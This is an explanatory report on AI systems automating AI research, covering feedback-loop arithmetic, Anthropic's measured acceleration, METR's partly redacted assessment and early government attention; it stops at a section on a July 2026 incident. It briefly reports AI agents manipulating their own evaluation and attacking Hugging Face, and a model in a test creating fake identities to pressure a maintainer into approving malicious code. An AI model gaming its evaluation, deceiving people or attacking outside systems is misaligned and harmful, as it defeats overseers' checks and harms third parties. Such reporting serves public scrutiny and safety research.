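# Whether governments have taken up the debate on AI that automates AI research, and why laboratories keep accelerating

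## What automated AI research is and why it raises a question for governments

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development: writing code, running experiments, analysing results and, in its strongest form, choosing what to work on. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already use their own models this way every day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their scientists think the practice could speed up AI progress until people can no longer follow it or steer it. Sceptics expect shortages of chips, data or good ideas to limit it well before that. The companies are continuing in the meantime, and governments have had to work out whether they have a role.

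### How a laboratory makes a model

A new model starts with ideas for improving the last one, such as cleaner data, a changed architecture or a new kind of training exercise. Researchers choose which ideas to try, engineers turn them into code and datasets, and the team tests them in small experiments. Whatever works goes into a large training run, which staff monitor for crashes and odd behaviour. They then evaluate the finished model for ability and danger, and the results suggest the next ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) groups this work into four activities: ideas, experiment design, running experiments and analysis. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, divides it into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement).

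AI has largely taken over the coding step of AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code. Models are also very good at working toward a goal someone else has set, such as making a training program run faster without breaking it.

The models only assist with longer and vaguer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. Among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required someone to step in at least once. The company leaves it to people to set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

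This is roughly the division that AI researchers expected two years earlier, when the interviewees in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) said engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Whether judgement will stay with people is less clear. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model of the previous November. But Anthropic picked these moments because the human had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. On a separate set of moments where the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. These results are some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, though they come from an interested party, and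 they are only weak evidence that judgement will soon be automated.

### Assistance, whole projects and self-improvement

People use the phrase "AI that does AI research" to mean at least three different things. The least automated is assistance, in which a person runs the project and an AI system speeds up parts of it. Most of what the laboratories describe is still assistance, even when the system does very large parts of the project.

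Anthropic has published one case of a system carrying a whole research project from hypothesis to result. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

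Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, goes further: with little or no human involvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build their own. The term causes confusion. In a staff note from METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI models can do, two researchers found that some writers use it for any case where a model's abilities contribute to its own improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for full autonomy. The narrow meaning is more useful, because RSI in the loosest sense has been under way for years and hardly needs a debate. No laboratory claims to have achieved RSI in the narrow sense.

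Any of these could lead to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability, but would not necessarily do so. If a company replaced every researcher with an AI system that did the same work at the same speed and cost, its research would be fully automated but no faster than before. To speed up, it would need more researchers, or faster or smarter ones, and the extra effort would have to keep producing discoveries.

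### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later extended the argument and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that "unquestionably" is the weak word in Good's sentence. A better machine may design its successor faster, but the successor may be harder to design. Good's conclusion requires the first effect to outweigh the second, and he gave no reason in that sentence why it must.

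A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that each doubling of their capability doubles the speed of the work. Count research effort as a running total of everything done so far, and let each doubling of that total yield *r* doublings of capability. If *r* is 2, the total has to grow only 1.4 times for capability to double. If *r* is 1, the total has to double too, and if *r* is one half it has to quadruple. So the researchers get faster with each round while the next step gets dearer, and everything depends on which of the two grows more quickly. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before it. Say the first takes a year:

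| Doubling of capability | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | under 3 years | 5 years | 31 years |

In the left-hand column, the doubling times shrink so fast that capability would become infinite after about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in this strict sense, as capability going to infinity in finite time. Some physical limit would slow growth before that point, but a great deal could happen first. In the middle column, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. In the right-hand column, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. When *r* is only a little above 1, growth speeds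 up gradually. At *r* = 1.2, for example, the fifth doubling takes 7.6 months instead of twelve.

Nobody knows the real value. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links and multiply them: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much models improve with better algorithms, and how much research productivity rises with more capable models. The loop sustains itself when the product exceeds 1. They had usable estimates for the first two links but almost no evidence for the third, so they calculated how strong it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark scores, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's researchers 15% more productive.

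Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the actual figure is about 9%. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that increase over a gain of 16 points. They think the staff overestimated. Dividing 9 by 15 puts the whole loop at about 0.6, on the falling side of the line. They call the calibration very rough and expect the number to rise, because recent models have added far more to research than early ones did.

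A loop below 1 still amplifies whatever growth in staff and chips a company pays for, so progress can speed up even if the loop can't run on its own. METR found in November 2026 that progress had sped up at Anthropic.

### What holds the loop down

*r* almost certainly varies, although the table holds it constant. For example, a ten-day research cycle might consist of five days writing and checking code and five days running an experiment on a cluster of fixed size. AI coders that work twice as fast cut the cycle to 7.5 days, and doubling their speed again cuts it to 6.25. However fast they get, the experiment still takes five days, so the pace of research can never more than double. The first doubling of coding speed brings 0.42 of a doubling in the pace of research, the second 0.26 and the third 0.15. A loop that would have an *r* of 2 with unlimited chips therefore averages an *r* of about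 0.8 over the first doubling of coding speed and less over each later one.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already met a small version of this limit, because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it. Experiments may be a more serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to the usual model a delay between an improvement and the faster research it brings, and a long delay slows even a strong feedback loop. Some gains also have a ceiling. If a piece of low-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

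These arguments do not prove the sceptics right. Computing power is not fixed, because more capable models bring in revenue that laboratories can spend on chips. METR's two researchers examined each bottleneck, did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Progress could also be uneven. Automated researchers might improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include much of programming and mathematics, but slowly at the messier work on which most of the economy depends.

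### From speculation to a company target

For most of its history, automated AI research was a subject for philosophers and futurists. It became a corporate goal with deadlines in October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI system at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made the same prediction on a livestream.

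On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the earlier target "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system is much less capable than a colleague, and closer to assistance than to RSI. OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to "aligned, full RSI", meaning self-improvement whose products still do what people intend, but it kept the 2028 date.

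### Why it is a public question

Most technology regulation starts from a product, such as a medicine or an aircraft, that an inspector tests before the public uses it. Automated AI research happens earlier, inside the company, on models that customers may never see, so a regulator who waits for a product launch may have nothing to inspect. The Indian Express, in its account of METR's November findings, reported that the systems behind the recent speed-up at Anthropic were unreleased internal ones.

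The effects reach beyond the company. Chan and colleagues worry that faster research could deliver the means of attack, in cyberspace or biology, before the defences against them, and that retraining schemes and legislatures would still work at their old pace. They also describe an "oversight gap" between the checking that a research process needs and the checking it gets. Automation might narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and free people's time for review. But it might also widen the gap, because the systems produce more work than anybody can read and a company with fewer researchers has fewer people who understand what it is building. Whether the gap narrows or widens is an empirical question, and the laboratories hold most of the evidence. Governments would have to decide what to make companies report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

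The former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told American senators that people now manage AI systems much as they would employees, but would end up like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, dependent on the staff's own account of what was going on. He asked for far more transparency, and for the leading laboratories to cut the share of computing they spend on AI research from around half to about a tenth. People still working at AI companies share the concern. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among its authors. OpenAI itself wants the law to make it and other companies publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). It has an interest in how such a law is written, but by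 asking for one it accepts that the matter is not purely internal.

How far a government has taken the subject up is a matter of degree, and four stages mark it off.

1. Awareness means that ministers, legislators or officials know that laboratories are automating their own research, and show it by speaking about it or hearing evidence on it. Concern about chatbots or jobs does not count. One witness raising the subject, as Kokotajlo did, gets a legislature this far and not necessarily further.
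2. A place on the agenda means that a body with power gives the subject time of its own, in an inquiry, a hearing or a negotiation between states.
3. Formal proposals or institutions are things on paper or on a payroll: the text of a bill, a draft regulation, or a public office with a mandate to measure automated AI research. A company's call for a law belongs here only once somebody in government has drafted one.
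4. Binding rules are duties in force that reach research inside the company and carry a penalty for breach. A voluntary pledge falls short of this however many chief executives sign it, and so does a law that begins to apply only when a model goes on sale.

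## What laboratories measure about their own acceleration, and who gets to see it

Almost everything outsiders know about the speed of AI research began as a company's private data. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that observers and policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of the pace because most of the research happens inside frontier laboratories. Governments therefore depend on what laboratories choose to measure and disclose.

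Anthropic has shared its data more widely than most laboratories. Its staff and managers see the raw figures, which its internal risk report summarises. Anthropic invited METR's researchers in for eleven weeks in 2026, and they read a large part of both the figures and the report. Everyone else relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

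### What the companies count

Most of the figures that laboratories publish measure automation, meaning how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's June essay, which gave the 80% figure for merged code, also reported that a typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic warns that this measures quantity rather than quality and is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. But Thomas Kwa of METR argues, in a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions eight times the code still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

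Anthropic also repeatedly tests how much a model can speed up training code. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody has audited any of the figures in the essay, including these.

In September Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" overstates Claude's role, because people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passes on one extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Six months of data can't show whether the trend will continue, especially if the last tasks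 are the hardest to hand over.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* similarly measures how long a task the company's agents can finish and how often a person has to step in. OpenAI has also said that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express reported in November, but this is a statement of confidence, not a measurement. Google has let outsiders examine a related risk. Along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, it took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might go rogue. METR's November assessment of research speed covers only Anthropic.

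Measures of automation do not show whether a company's models are improving faster. That requires comparing the current rate of improvement with an earlier one. If a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 19, its acceleration factor is 1.9. Anthropic had the data to calculate such a figure well before anyone outside the company did.

### What Anthropic's staff believe

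METR reports on informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. In October 2026, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons why: people put little effort into their answers, and a company does not speed up as much as the individuals in it. One researcher told METR that some experiments previously had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, and that colleagues now use AI to try many more ideas. But many of those extra experiments may be worth little. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) points out that an experiment that takes an afternoon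 to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping.

Even so, a company may move only twice as fast when its individual researchers see a twelvefold gain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backwards to the gain for researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps.

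1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Suppose that each used to supply half of the growth. If compute goes on growing at its old rate and total growth doubles, algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, algorithmic progress has to rise 2.5 times. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that with a given amount of computing power, progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
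3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each further one takes more work. After several months at the higher speed, the necessary gain in labour might be about tenfold.

Cotra finds it striking that this result is so close to the polls. The calculation is a useful check that the two numbers can both be true, but it depends on several choices that could have been made differently, and it assumes the doubling that sceptics dispute.

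Before METR's assessment, the safety organisation Redwood Research had doubted a much smaller claim, that AI had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI is as useful as letting every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. People who answer a Slack poll probably have something looser in mind, such as how long their last few tasks would have taken by hand.

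### The public and private risk reports

Anthropic's managers use evidence like this to make a judgement in the company's periodic risk reports. Each report has a public version and a fuller private one, and Anthropic decides what goes into both.

METR (2026) had already found the reasoning thin in the February report, the first of that year. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The staff survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. The argument also neglected the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Readers could not fill these gaps from the public text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied heavily on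 material that Anthropic did not publish, including its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

By August, Anthropic was measuring its acceleration against a factor of 2, roughly the threshold its safety rules set for dramatic acceleration. It said in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning the models scored so well that the tests no longer captured further improvement.

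The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's account of METR's review. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private text that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

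The public sentence was technically accurate if the central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would have concluded that Anthropic knew it was below the line, when the private text showed that it couldn't be sure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

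METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that it already has.

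thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the August edition with a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. But people outside the company know that the sentence about the factor of 2 left something out only because an outside reader saw the private version.

### What METR found

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around fifteen interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own analyses and forecasts. It worked most closely with the two Anthropic employees it believed knew most about measuring this kind of acceleration.

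The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through, on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

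The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models account for part of this result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR dated models by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them, which places an internal model on the same timeline as those the public eventually gets. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied that model, had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer internal models. Somebody who followed only the published documents would have seen lower numbers throughout the autumn, although the documents may not all use the same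 baseline:

| Document | Who could read it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August, public version | Anyone | Less than 2 |
| Risk report, August, private version | Anthropic and METR | Just under 2, plausibly more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | Anyone | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Anyone | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | Anyone, with redactions | 1.9 on the index |

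The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or statistical method. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

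METR's overall conclusion therefore rests on more than the index. Most of the team came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. These numbers express the team's judgement after it had seen all the evidence, and its members disagreed considerably. Some commentary has wrongly presented the numbers as a confidence interval.

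METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like a surge. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes in practice.

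### How much of it is due to AI

A company's progress can speed up because it hired well or bought more chips, not only because of AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first picked up in late 2025, and that AI's share of the speedup has grown since. By October 2026 it put that share at perhaps 80%, a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

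The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be making its research about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large effect, but well short of what a casual reader would infer from the Slack polls, and it comes mainly from AI assisting people. METR heard of "signs of life" from fully autonomous work, which cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

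METR's evaluators also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. This is evidence against the sceptical argument that a fixed supply of chips will quickly cap the benefit of faster coding. The evidence is weak, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment.

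### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the redacted material, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts.

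The loss is serious because the remaining evidence is weaker than what was lost. The index alone is consistent with almost any estimate from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on a factor of about 2, based partly on material it cannot show. It says that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

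Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish called them commercially sensitive and said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but still thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

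Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since describing the techniques behind a sudden gain would help a rival, and if rapid acceleration is dangerous, so is spreading it. But a company preparing to sell shares also has commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed without seeing what was withheld. A rough overall estimate of algorithmic progress would probably also be less useful to a rival than a description of the methods behind it. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

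METR's other work with the companies required much less secrecy. METR stated that participants in the *Frontier Risk Report* had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Anthropic could veto the whole publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had only the internal risk report to work from. Companies may redact less when the evaluator has seen little that a competitor would want. If so, the deepest investigations will tend to be the hardest to check.

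Government testers could not easily fill the gap with their current work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, as does its American counterpart, called CAISI until autumn 2026. These tests can reveal a good deal about how a model behaves. In one AISI test, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. But testing a model does not show how much faster its maker now works, and METR needed company records and interviews to assess that.

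An official body would need to get the same records, either by invitation or through reporting duties such as California's. thezvi thinks Congress should want to see the full METR report and should subpoena Anthropic. So far, a private non-profit that Anthropic chose to give access has seen more than any other organisation.

On the day METR's assessment came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish a report "in the coming weeks" with its own analysis of its speed and of where it stands against its safety rules. A second analysis would be useful if it gave enough detail for outsiders to compare it with METR's. But Anthropic has an interest in the conclusions, and it would again decide what to leave out.

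### Whether research is really accelerating

The November result surprised close observers. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that the evaluators' expectations shaped the result.

Until then, the public evidence had allowed a less alarming interpretation, since released models showed a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no clear change in the trend. Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling, though it put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. After a single jump, progress should have returned to its old rate, but METR considered a lasting change more plausible given its data on the unreleased models that followed. The question remains open because the data on the newest models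 cover only a few months and the benchmarks are becoming saturated.

The technology writer Ramez Naam raised a different doubt in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's assessment can't refute that reading, because it contains no data on OpenAI and mainly measures tasks with checkable answers. Models could be improving twice as fast on such tasks while getting little better at open-ended research. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly specified work.

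METR's finding is least relevant to the question Cunningham and colleagues asked, which was whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. Even a loop as weak as their rough estimate of 0.6 amplifies growth from other sources, so Anthropic could be moving twice as fast and still be far from an intelligence explosion. Cotra's simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, assumes the acceleration compounds and reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. This requires each gain in capability to bring a large enough gain in research speed, and Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence for that link.

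The Slack polls allow a crude test of the link. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, 15% more research productivity per point on the Epoch index, amounts to a doubling about every five points. Anthropic's staff say that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. If the newer model was less than five points better, and the staff judged their own productivity correctly, the loop would have become self-sustaining. But Anthropic uses its own version of the index, and emoji responses to a Slack poll are poor evidence for such a large claim.

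## How the subject reached governments between 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the heads of three laboratories told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told Parliament that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. Between those dates politicians in London and Washington spoke often about the dangers of AI, but only occasionally about automated AI research. The distinction matters in practice because a law against AI-designed weapons, for instance, could leave a laboratory's own research unregulated.

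| Date | Event | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Downing Street meeting and Bletchley summit | AI danger in general, and the speed of progress |
| February 2025 | Peter Kyle's speech in Munich | AI danger in general |
| 2025 | House hearing on AI and China | Mostly general; one member asked about automated research |
| April 2026 | House roundtable | AI danger in general |
| Mid-2026 | Senator Banks's letter to federal agencies | Self-improving AI |
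| July 2026 or later | House bill on monitoring self-improving AI | Automated research itself |
| 4 September 2026 | Commons committee chair's letter on the Hugging Face break-in | AI danger in general |
| 8–11 September 2026 | Reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation | Mostly general |
| 30 September 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's Senate testimony | Automated research itself, raised by a witness |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham's statement to Parliament | Automated research itself |

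### Warnings about speed, 2023 to 2025

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security, and that the pace was "surprising even to them". His account doesn't mention AI systems doing AI research. Sunak announced the institute in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, during a summit of world leaders on AI safety.

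The next British government also discussed the dangers of AI only in general. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and changed the institute's name from Safety to Security. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he mostly described dangers from people using AI, such as state-sponsored hacking, or a video call on which thieves used deepfakes to pose as bank officials and stole $25 million. But he added that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control.

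Kyle went a little further in *Letter AI Security Institute*. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves" if people did not keep them in check. This is closer to the worry about automated research but still distinct, because a model could escape control without having helped to develop AI.

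In the United States, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised the risks of automated AI research at a 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* treats the hearing as a turning point. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work.) Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a state could lose control of a superintelligent system, leaving the whole world to deal with it. Her Republican colleague Dusty Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Even so, most of the hearing was about beating China.

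Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the witnesses, could have explained the subject better than almost anyone. One commentator, thezvi, judged in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark said many helpful things but "constantly pulled back from the brink", dwelling on lesser concerns when he had openings to tell lawmakers something important. Clark was more outspoken by September 2026, when he had put his name to a paper on whether automated research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

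### How many lawmakers

*What Washington says about AGI* is the closest thing to a count of lawmakers who had noticed the subject. Its author used Claude to research every congressperson's public statements on AI, then used GPT-4o to score how "AGI-pilled" each one was, meaning roughly how seriously they took the prospect of AGI. About 20 of the 535 members scored as AGI-pilled. For another 151, Claude found no substantial statement on AI. The author checked the printed quotations and some of the scores, but warns that the scores are noisy.

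Presumably far fewer members had raised recursive self-improvement. The post quotes nearly everyone on its list, and only Moran's quotation mentions automated AI research. He wanted public investment in ways of overseeing it, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. About a third of those on the list worried mainly about losing a race to China. The quotations appear to predate the summer of 2026, so more members have probably raised recursive self-improvement since.

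### Washington in the spring and summer of 2026

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The Associated Press reported that the discussion quickly turned existential, but members' fears ranged widely. They brought up federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography, the climate, and the possibility of a model with moral objections stopping the American military from using lethal force. Several worried about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it was so good at hacking. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

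AP's account of the roundtable includes no question about AI building AI, although by then Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had spoken about superintelligence at the 2025 hearing, warned at the roundtable that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security.

In June, Anthropic's essay on AI building itself brought recursive self-improvement to officials' attention in plain terms. Axios' *AI+ Government*, a newsletter for people who work on public policy, covered the essay in its fourth item, after news of a bill prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over classified work.

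Around the same time, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to federal agencies. According to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*, he asked them to evaluate systems that could improve themselves without human oversight, and he wanted the testing to be voluntary. LeoDex writes mainly for cryptocurrency investors and only summarizes the letter. If the summary is right, Banks was asking about automated research itself before the events that alarmed most of his colleagues.

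A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, followed. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a direct response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Pat Harrigan, who is leading the bill with Whitesides, said AI was beginning to play a role in "building the next generation of AI itself". He wants federal scientists to be able to measure this before it advances too fast for them to keep up.

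### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, gives these details in its summary of a letter that AISI later sent to Burnham.

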